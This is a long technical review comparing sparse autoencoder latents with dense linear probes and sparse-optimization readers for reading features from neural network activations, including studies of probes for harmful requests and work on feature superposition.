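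They tested SAE probes on 1,024 latents along with other methods, and their plots show each method separately. But the averages they quote combine the five best probes of any kind, so these figures do not show whether latents help when positive examples are this rare. They report that SAE probes kept improving with more spam written by a language model, even when the enlarged set was 10 or 20 times the size of the original, while most other probes did best with a smaller addition. This is a reason to test SAE probes further in this setting, but not yet evidence that they beat dense probes.

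### Test texts unlike the training texts

The eight shifted test sets of Kantamneni and colleagues included translated sentences, altered names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The "living room" latent mentioned earlier shows how an SAE probe can fail on translated text. The latent's AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

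The latent's description was accurate for English but did not indicate that the latent would do poorly on French. The latent for scientific materials, which had ranked last for relevance, did slightly better on the French sentences, at 0.65, and the researchers did not establish why.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to study a property of more practical interest, whether a user's request to a chatbot has a harmful purpose. Two of the researchers also worked on the study of 113 datasets, so the two results are not fully independent. The team combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals, and counted a request as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. For the shifted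 test set, they held back some of the jailbreaks and some of the methods for making harmless prompts look harmful, and drew the requests from other collections.

A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new texts similar to the training data and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single latent could fit even the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar texts, but it did clearly worse on the shifted ones. The researchers had expected the sparse probe to handle the shift better than the dense one, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have been less able to learn accidental cues. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

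They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar texts and 0.048 lower on shifted ones. A probe on the reconstruction draws on every active latent, so the small number of latents in the sparse probes cannot explain this loss. The SAE must have discarded information that mattered mostly for the shifted texts. A dictionary can therefore look adequate on ordinary test data and still lack information that a probe needs on other data.

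Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations for the poor sparse probes. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAE may also have latents for accidental cues that are just as good as those for harmful intent, in which case sparsity gives no reason to prefer the right latents. The reconstruction result supports the second explanation but does not rule out the others. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool.

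Dense probes do not always generalize so well to different texts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested probes for answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They trained the probes on 2,000 questions about short passages, reading the activations of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model at layer 31. Half the questions could not be answered from the passage. On similar questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and dense probes about 90%.

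The ranking was less clear on other kinds of question. Some latents matched the dense probe on another set of passage questions, and both kinds of probe did well on equations that either gave or withheld a needed variable. When the question asked the age of a person who was either a celebrity or unknown, the dense probe did badly and a few of the latents did considerably better. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Using several latents at once improved accuracy on the original kind of question but was no better than the best single latent on the other kinds.

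Heindrich and colleagues found other latents, at layer 20, that did predict answerability for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. A search based on the original passage questions had not selected them. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from choosing latents using only one kind of text, and a better selection method might help. The dense probe has a similar problem, since it was also trained on one kind of text and its performance on the others varied widely.

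### How the comparison depends on pooling

Most comparisons so far have used a single token from each text. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic instead max-pooled each SAE latent over all the tokens, and they reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting text related to bioweapons. They pooled the raw activations in the same way for their baseline, but max pooling suits latents much better than raw coordinates. A latent's maximum is its strongest response anywhere in the text, while the maximum of a coordinate that mixes many features usually means little. The pooled vector of raw activations also combines values from unrelated positions.

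Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger dense baseline that learns which tokens to read. If h<sub>t</sub> is the activation vector at token t, this attention-pooled probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

Training adjusts a vector q, which determines how much weight each token receives, and a vector v, which determines what the probe reads at each token. If one sentence in a long message is hateful, the probe can put nearly all its weight on that sentence without using an SAE.

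The choice of baseline changed the result considerably. Last-token SAE probes beat last-token dense probes on 2.2 percent of the datasets, and max-pooled SAE probes beat the same dense probes on 19.6 percent. When the researchers used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled probes for both SAE and dense methods, the SAE share fell to 8.7 percent. They describe a sample of 60 datasets but list results for 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop is five datasets, so its exact size deserves little weight.

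In their detailed results, the best approach depends on the task. The SAE column below gives the best result from six SAE probes, which differed in the SAE they used and in how they combined the tokens.

| Property | Dense, last token (AUC) | Best SAE probe (AUC) | Dense, attention-pooled (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
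| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

The SAE leads on three of these four tasks if we compare only the first two numeric columns, but on only one, by 0.002, if we include the third.

The most favorable recent evidence for SAE probes comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They used an SAE with about 512,000 latents, max-pooled each latent over the text, and trained a logistic regression on the 1,000 most promising.

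These probes generally beat dense last-token probes, except on sentiment, where they did worse when training data were scarce. Tillman and Mossing think that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment and that pooling mainly adds noise. SAE probes that use only the last token did better on this task, which supports this explanation.

Max pooling did not help the dense probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues had also found. But Tillman and Mossing did not try an attention-pooled dense probe, which can also draw on the whole text. Their results show that pooled latents are better than a single raw vector, but not whether they are better than such a probe.

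Tillman and Mossing also max-pooled the encoder's scores before the activation function had set any of them to zero. The probes did about as well, so the improvement did not depend on sparse activity. Each of these scores is a linear function of the activations at one token. The SAE appears to have helped by supplying directions along which the maximum over a text is informative, and raw coordinates do not provide such directions.

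Tillman and Mossing also brought the information together by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and training a dense probe on the last token of the combined prompt. This method needed the fewest labeled examples of those they compared, and it matched the SAE probes when examples were plentiful. It also generalized better to passages unlike the training data, such as those in other languages. In two of four such tests, SAE probes did worse on the new kind of passage than ordinary dense probes with the same accuracy on the familiar kind. However, the model has to process the added question, while an SAE can reuse activations the model has already computed.

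Pooling helps less when the model has gathered the information at one token. Smith and colleagues found that max pooling was only slightly better than reading a token near the end of the user's message. They suggest that the model collects information about harmful intent at the token that marks the end of the message.

### Two cases where one latent fell short

Two studies from 2026 compare single latents with the full activation vector on tasks far from ordinary text classification.

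In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried to predict when GPT-2 small would make a mistake completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged the latents at layer 8 over the last three tokens and trained logistic regressions to tell the failures from the successes.

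| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best single latent | 0.839 |
| Top 10 latents | 0.837 |
| Top 50 latents | 0.920 |
| Top 100 latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The last three scores differ by less than the variation between test splits, so 100 latents did as well as the raw vector. One latent did clearly worse. The latents seem to have been ranked using all 300 prompts, including those later held out, which would have favored the small sets.

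The best latent was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active on exactly the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of them. Predicting failure whenever a prompt mentions keys correctly flags 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes, which gives an AUC of 0.838, almost identical to the latent's. The latent detected a word that happened to go with failure in these prompts.

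The latent does not appear to cause the mistakes either. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed its contribution from the activations, the model's accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. When they generated new prompts with four other random seeds, GPT-2 again failed on most of the prompts about keys, but a different latent ranked first each time. The dense probe may well have relied on the same word, but the researchers could at least use the latent's name as a clue.

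The second study, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026), examined a network that estimates where neutrinos come from, using flashes of light recorded by the IceCube detector in Antarctic ice. The network summarizes each event in 256 numbers, and the study's SAE had 1,024 latents. A linear probe on the 256 numbers predicted the error in the network's estimate with an AUC of 0.925. Linear probes also recovered measures of the shape of the light pattern, with R-squared values from 0.46 to 0.65. No single latent passed the study's tests for the error or for any of the shape measures.

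The latents faced a stricter test than the probe, because only they had to stay predictive after the researchers matched events on other variables, such as brightness. Even so, a search limited to single latents would have missed information that is clearly available in the representation. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance, so the dictionary most likely spreads this information over many latents. But Google DeepMind's results show that even a small reconstruction error can matter.

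### Which replies the evidence supports

Supporters of sparse features point out, correctly, that a dense probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, for example, found sparse latents that varied with a particle's direction, though nobody had planned to look for them. None of these latents passed the team's controls, so they remain unconfirmed leads. Finding unlabeled properties also matters little once the experimenter has chosen a property to test, because a sparse probe then needs labels too, both to select the latents and to fit the weights.

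In principle, the experimenter could select a latent by its description, without labels, but descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

The full 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no average advantage on very small datasets or with corrupted labels, though they did win on individual datasets. This is evidence against the weaker reply that sparse probes should at least need fewer labels. Heindrich and colleagues cite a 2024 post on the work, by Kantamneni and three coauthors, as showing an advantage in both conditions.

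The objection that a dense direction may mix several cues is better founded. While studying harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the latents contributed to the near-perfect dense probe's success. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone, though they add that simpler methods might have found the problem with more time.

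But sparse probes rely on accidental cues too. In one dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, a punctuation latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT samples ended in a period more often. In another, a latent described as representing mathematical and programming notation identified a news category with an AUC of 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text. Latents can make such cues easier to notice, but a probe restricted to a few latents can still rely on them. The tests with shifted texts also suggest this, since a probe that relied on fewer accidental cues should have handled the shift better, and sparse probes mostly handled it worse.

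The remaining reply is that the studies disagree because they used different pooling and baselines. The experiments with attention-pooled probes partly support this, since a stronger baseline more than halved the number of SAE wins. The reply also applies to the uneven comparison by Gallifant and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in their models, data, classifiers and ways of selecting latents. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time. When the property is known in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe on the original activations and giving any SAE probe the same number of labels.

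## The case for changing the reader before changing the unit

The dispute over whether to probe SAE latents or raw activations is mostly about units, and both sides use similar readers. Dense linear probes and SAE encoders both apply fixed weights to every input in a single pass.

Some researchers argue that experimenters should change the reader before they change the unit. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, a reader that makes a single fixed pass may miss a feature that is present. A reader that solves a new optimization problem for each input, to find the few features that best explain that vector, may still detect it. On this view, a low score from either kind of probe may reflect a limit of the reader and not a gap in the representation.

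### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that earlier work, including *Toy Models of Superposition*, often treated as one. They define a feature as a function a<sub>i</sub> that assigns a number to every text x, whether or not any model represents that feature.

Linear representation is the claim that the model builds its activations as the weighted sum of feature directions described earlier, with a direction w<sub>i</sub> for each feature.

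Linear accessibility is a claim about reading the values back. It holds on a set of inputs S if each feature also has a probe vector b<sub>i</sub> such that

$$\lvert\, b_i \cdot h(x) - a_i(x) \,\rvert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

where ε is the largest error that the experimenter will accept. Inserting the weighted sum for h splits the reading into two parts:

$$b_i \cdot h = (b_i \cdot w_i)\,a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot w_j)\,a_j$$

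The first part is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. To keep the interference small, b<sub>i</sub> must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, which may still overlap with w<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores "mentions a cat" along (1, 0) and "is happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat direction also picks up 0.6 times the happiness value. The probe vector (1, −0.75) removes this error, because its product with the cat direction is 1 and with the happy direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

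A feature's probe vector can therefore differ from the direction that stores it, and Garg and colleagues show that the two can be almost perpendicular. An SAE latent's encoder weights and decoder column also often point in different directions, and researchers have been unsure which is the "true" feature. Under this framework both can be right, because the decoder column estimates how the model stores the feature and the encoder weights estimate how to read it.

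Exact probe vectors exist for all the features only if there are no more features than dimensions. If there are more, some interference is unavoidable, and a linearly represented feature may not be linearly accessible.

### Two features in one number

The earlier example from Shi and colleagues is small enough to work out in full. In it, h = a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p.

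The best linear reader has an R-squared equal to the squared correlation between a<sub>1</sub> and h. The variance of a<sub>1</sub> is p(1 − p), the variance of h is twice that, and the covariance of the two is p(1 − p). Therefore

$$R^2_{\text{linear}} = \frac{[\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The probability p cancels, so making the features rarer does not help. At p = 0.05, the best linear reader predicts 0.55 when h is 1, 0.05 when h is 0, and −0.45 when h is −1. The last prediction is far off, because h = −1 means the first feature is absent.

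The ReLU reader turns that −1 into 0. It errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p<sup>2</sup>, so

$$R^2_{\text{ReLU}} = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0.947 at p = 0.05.

Using AUC leads to a different conclusion. An input with the first feature has h = 1, or h = 0 if the second feature is also active. An input without the first feature has h = 0, or h = −1 if the second is active. When one input of each kind is compared, the input with the first feature has the higher h unless both have h = 0. Such ties have probability p(1 − p) and count as half, so the AUC of h as a score for the first feature is 1 − p(1 − p)/2.

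| Reader, at p = 0.05 | R-squared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear reader | 0.500 | 0.976 |
| ReLU reader | 0.947 | 0.975 |

The linear reader explains only half of the feature's variance, as measured by R-squared, but its AUC is slightly higher than the ReLU reader's because the ReLU's clipping creates a few more ties. It ranks the inputs well but estimates the feature's values badly. Most of the probes compared in the previous section were classifiers scored by AUC or accuracy, so this example gives no reason to think they missed anything. The example matters for experiments that measure how strongly a feature fires.

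In this example, no reader, including sparse optimization, can tell whether both features are active or neither is, because h is 0 in both cases. Sparse optimization can do better than a ReLU only if the layer has enough dimensions to keep different combinations of features apart.

### How many dimensions each reader needs

Suppose a layer stores n features, at most k of which are active on any input. (Here k counts active features, not the units a sparse probe may use.) The number of dimensions d the layer needs depends on the reader.

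The theory of compressed sensing, which mathematicians developed for recovering signals from few measurements, gives the answer for sparse optimization. The reader takes h and the directions as given. Among all the sets of values that reproduce h exactly, it picks the one with the smallest total size:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a'} \sum_i \lvert a'_i \rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a'_i\, w_i = h$$

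If the directions are suitably random, this procedure exactly recovers every combination of up to k active features when d is at least on the order of k log(n/k).

A linear reader that must be accurate on every combination needs many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that order k<sup>2</sup> log n is enough and that d must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

The k<sup>2</sup> arises because interference from several features can add up. The total error stays below ε if each of the k active features contributes less than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly the square root of (log n)/d, so keeping the overlap below ε/k takes about k<sup>2</sup> log n/ε<sup>2</sup> dimensions.

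Proving that no other arrangement avoids this is harder, because the probe vectors may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider the n-by-n table of all products b<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>, which has rank at most d in d dimensions. A table with values near 1 on the diagonal and tiny values elsewhere has a high rank, so if d is too small, some off-diagonal values must exceed ε/k. By applying this argument to every large subset of the features, they show that at least one probe vector interferes this strongly with 2k other features. At least k of these errors have the same sign, so on an input where exactly k of those features are active, the errors add up to more than ε.

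Garg and colleagues show that asking only whether a feature is present, as AUC does in the two-feature example, does little to avoid the bound. For features that are either 0 or 1, a linear score with a fixed threshold still needs nearly k<sup>2</sup> dimensions if it has to be right on every combination. Adding an offset and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, doesn't change this. The two-feature example is consistent with the result, since its readers fail when both features are active.

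The bound therefore applies to a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent, but not strictly to a TopK latent, whose cutoff changes from input to input. It also does not apply to a probe that combines many latents, because the encoder and the probe then form a two-layer network. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer readers for future work.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put numbers into the two formulas. For a million features with 100 active at once, using natural logarithms,

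$$100 \times \ln 10{,}000 \approx 920 \qquad\qquad \frac{100^2}{\ln 100} \times \ln 10{,}000 = 20{,}000$$

A typical layer of a language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is well above 920 and far below 20,000, so sparse optimization should succeed where a linear reader must sometimes fail.

This calculation sets the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, so it can't establish that conclusion for any real model. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the constant for sparse optimization was about 2, which raises 920 to 1,840 but doesn't change the outcome of the comparison. The constant for the linear reader is unknown and depends on ε. If it were 0.2, 4,000 dimensions would satisfy the bound.

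The numbers behind the figure of 20,000 also don't meet the theorem's condition for features with graded values. It requires ε to be larger than √5 · k<sup>3/2</sup>/√n, which is about 2.2 here, although the features only range from −1 to 1. The numbers do meet the looser condition for features that are 0 or 1. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where k is of the order of log n, or about 14 for a million features. With 14 active features, the formula that gave 20,000 dimensions for the linear reader gives about 830, well within the size of a typical layer.

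### Worst-case and typical combinations

A reader that has to work on every input must handle the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studied a milder requirement, in which a set of k active features is fixed before all the feature directions are drawn at random. The interference in any one reading is then a sum of about k small terms with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the interference grows with the square root of k rather than with k.

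If the activations contain no noise, Vompa's result is that reading each feature along its own direction keeps all n errors below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

For a fixed error and failure probability, order k log n dimensions are therefore enough, even for a linear reader.

This does not contradict the bound of nearly k<sup>2</sup>. The theorem of Garg and colleagues fixes the directions first, so the reader must work for every possible set of active features. A million features have about 10<sup>442</sup> sets of 100. In Vompa's theorem, the set is fixed before the directions are drawn at random, and they are unlikely to be bad for that one set. A layer can thus be large enough for a linear reader to succeed on nearly all sets but too small for it to succeed on all of them.

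The table applies the three formulas to a million features, with all constants set to 1.

| Reader and guarantee | Dimensions, 14 active | Dimensions, 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, every combination | 160 | 920 |
| Linear reader, every combination | 830 | 20,000 |
| Linear reader, one fixed combination with high probability | 190 | 1,400 |

Vompa's formula has explicit constants, so we can check how much they affect the result. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 2,100 dimensions for 14 active features and 15,300 for 100, roughly eleven times the figures in the last row. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer dimensions may be enough. The choice of constants can still determine whether a layer of 4,096 dimensions is large enough by this formula, and nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real language model.

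Both theorems also leave out how training arranges features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. When the compressed layer was very small, or when training penalized large weights, words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions. As a result, the presence of "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas". This interference is usually helpful, since a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. A linear reader may therefore do better on ordinary text than the theory of independent features suggests.

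The same overlap causes errors when the usual pattern doesn't hold. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the features that usually accompany "Christmas" are missing. If linear readers have a weakness, it should appear when familiar features occur in combinations that were absent from the training data.

### Solving for the features on each input

Barin-Pacela and colleagues built their experiments around such combinations. Their simplest case has three features in a plane, with two active at a time and values between 0 and 1. The training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3. The probe has to tell whether feature 1 is above 0.5.

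Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others, so that w<sub>3</sub> = −w<sub>1</sub>/2 − w<sub>2</sub>. A linear reader can classify the training data perfectly by writing the vector in terms of w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and returning the coefficient of w<sub>1</sub>. On the new combination, it returns a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>3</sub>/2. If a<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and a<sub>3</sub> = 0.8, the result is 0.3 and the reader misses the feature. The formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive gives an accuracy of 75 percent for this arrangement, with all the errors being misses.

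Sparse optimization gets the same input right. The sets of values that reproduce this vector all have the form

$$(a_1, a_2, a_3) = (0.7 + t/2,\;\; t,\;\; 0.8 + t)$$

for some number t. Since these features are never negative, t can't be negative either, and the total is smallest at t = 0, which gives the true values. The procedure needs no training examples of features 1 and 3 together, because it uses only the vector and the three directions. It does need to know that the features are never negative. If negative values were allowed, t = −0.8 would give a smaller total and the wrong answer.

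The SAEs that Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on this kind of data failed on the new combination. With a hidden layer of 256 units added to the encoder, the SAE reconstructed familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it still assigned the new points to pairs of features from the training data. In this example, using a more powerful encoder did not work as well as solving each input separately.

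For larger problems they used FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), a standard method from 2009. For a given dictionary D and input h, it finds the code z that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert z_i \rvert$$

This resembles the quantity that SAE training minimizes, but FISTA keeps the dictionary fixed and adjusts the code for one input:

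1. Start with a code of zeros.
2. Compute the residual h − Dz, the part of the vector that the code does not yet explain.
3. Change each latent in proportion to how well its column matches the residual.
4. Move every latent toward zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross zero.
5. Return to step 2, starting slightly beyond the new code in the direction of the latest change, which speeds up the search.

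In the first round the residual is h itself, so the procedure compares every column with h and removes the weak matches, much as an SAE encoder does. Later rounds differ because the residual no longer contains the part of the vector that one latent already explains, so other latents with similar columns match the residual less closely. A latent that fired wrongly in an early round can then fall back to zero.

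This accuracy requires more computation. Each round multiplies once by the dictionary and once by its transpose, which takes about as much arithmetic as two passes through an SAE encoder. The 200 rounds that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used for evaluation on language models therefore take about as much arithmetic as 400 encoder passes.

### Held-out combinations with known features

The main experiments used artificial activations with between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A logistic regression then predicted from each method's codes whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

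FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97 percent accurate on the held-out combinations, regardless of the number of features. The activations therefore contained the information, and a suitable reader could extract it.

Nobody has the true dictionary of a real model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested a version that learns one. It alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 features, this version was about 92 percent accurate on the held-out combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the activations. With many more features, it was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

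To find which part of the SAE caused the poor recovery, they kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They measured recovery by matching each true feature with one latent and averaging the correlations, with 1 being perfect. The SAE encoders scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and FISTA with the same dictionaries scored about the same. FISTA with a dictionary it learned itself scored between 0.75 and 0.95 at first, but it too declined as the number of features grew, to about 0.3 at 10,000. Varying λ over a wide range brought only modest gains.

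Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the learned dictionary. With 5,000 features, the dictionary columns learned by both the SAEs and the alternating method had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions, where 1 is a perfect match. If the columns point the wrong way, solving more carefully for their coefficients can't recover the true features.

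TopK SAEs were an exception in small problems. With 100 features, their dictionary columns had an average similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA with a TopK dictionary scored 0.87 on held-out combinations. In another experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's own codes leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even on familiar combinations. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a better reader helps once the dictionary is nearly right.

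The results support this view's premise more than its recommendation. One fixed pass can miss features that per-input optimization finds. But sparse optimization requires a dictionary, so an experimenter must choose the units before using this reader, whereas a dense probe requires only labels.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also suggest that their findings explain why SAE probes did poorly on shifted texts. This is plausible but unproven, because the shifted test sets were not designed to separate familiar features from new combinations of them. Dense probes should also have done poorly on new combinations, yet the dense probe for harmful requests had an AUC of 0.999 on shifted texts, so whatever it detected was evidently accessible to a linear reader.

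### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested real models on eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench. They trained separate logistic regressions on the raw activations, on SAE codes, and on codes from FISTA with its own learned dictionary. They used layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 2,048 latents, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384. The table gives mean accuracy over the eight datasets and three training runs.

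| Model | Raw activations | SAE codes | FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by between 0.31 and 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six of the eight, but by only 0.17 points on average. On Pythia-70M, its average lead over raw activations was also 0.17 points, about the size of the reported variation for the raw-activation probe (0.16). The Pythia-70M SAE was trained on only 50,000 tokens, so it may be weaker than the public ones.

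The lead over SAE codes on Gemma-2-2B is therefore fairly convincing for this SAE, but the lead over a dense probe is too small to matter in most applications. The tests also drew training and test texts from the same distribution, whereas per-input optimization should help most when the distributions differ. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

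Vompa tried a compromise, an SAE whose encoder computes a first estimate and then refines it over several rounds. The test measured how well the SAE reconstructed activations, not whether it recovered a named property. On an image model, 16 rounds of refinement raised the share of variance explained from 70 to 76 percent. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, reconstruction did not improve. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10 without refinement and by 0.13 after 16 rounds.

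Another iterative encoder picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It reduced this damage to 0.04. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large activations in the language model, which this encoder removes first. More computation per input therefore does not guarantee a better reading, and the procedure has to suit the model.

### Whether a stronger reader finds too much

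The main objection to stronger readers is that they may compute a property the model never uses. Suppose a layer stores "is a question" and "is in French" separately. A neural network trained as a probe could combine the two and detect French questions, even if nothing in the model combines them. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the model has a concept of French questions.

Sparse optimization is less exposed to this problem than a neural-network probe. It solves for the code without the labels, which the experimenter uses only afterward to fit a linear probe to the codes. It also can only assign values to columns already in the dictionary, so it can't create a column for French questions if none exists. The remaining risk is that the dictionary itself contains columns that match nothing in the model, since FISTA returns a sparse code even for a wrong dictionary.

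The objection also applies to experiments restricted to linear readers. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Kaarel Hänni and coauthors about layers of ReLU neurons with suitable random weights. If the inputs are sparse yes-or-no features, a linear reader can tell from such a layer whether any given pair of features is active together, with an error that shrinks as the layer grows. Nobody trained these layers to compute the pairs, and no later layer uses them. A linear probe for "French and a question" could therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing about French questions.

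A better argument for linear readers concerns what the rest of the model can do with a feature. A neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly accessible feature in one step, but it cannot run 200 rounds of optimization. A linear reader with a threshold is therefore a close match for what the next layer can use directly. It is too weak to test what the activations contain, because a failure may only mean that the feature needs more work to extract.

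Vompa replies that a transformer has many layers and could spread the work among them. Earlier research has proved that transformers can do this kind of iterative sparse decoding, so a model might store features too densely for any single linear reader and still use them later. This shows only that such a model is possible, and Vompa acknowledges that we don't know how much language models do this. A feature that only sparse optimization can recover may therefore be unused or may matter several layers later, and only an experiment that changes the activations can tell us which.

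## Whether learned latents are stable and real enough to serve as units

In the experiments with sparse optimization, a better method of computing the latents could not make up for a dictionary whose columns pointed in the wrong directions. Every test that uses latents has the same weakness, because its result depends on the SAE as well as on the model. A layer may appear to have a unit for French with one SAE but not with another.

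Researchers disagree about how serious the problems with learned latents are. Some have found latents that fail in systematic ways, change from one training run to the next, or predict labels little better than partly random latents do. Others argue that a model's features can be unique in principle and that large SAEs with suitable settings find more and more of them.

### How a latent can misrepresent a feature

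Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check the answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and read the residual stream at the word itself. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the raw activations, then found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. No SAE's latents matched the probes' average F1.

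One reason is splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several latents. One SAE had a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". A probe on both latents does much better than a probe on either one alone.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on the word "short". A second latent fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

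When the researchers set this second latent to zero, the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply, but doing so had no significant effect if they first removed the S direction from the latent. The information was therefore present and the model was using it, even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

SAE training rewards this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the word "short" activates both features with strength 1. Then

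$$h = w_S + w_{\text{short}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{w_S + w_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An SAE with one column for each feature needs two active latents, with a total activation of 2. If the second column is the combined direction on the right, one latent with an activation of 1.41 is enough. Both SAEs reconstruct the vector exactly, so a penalty on active latents favors the combined column. Using it loses no information, because "short" always starts with S. In artificial data with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE learned all four correctly when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only together with a second, more general feature, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

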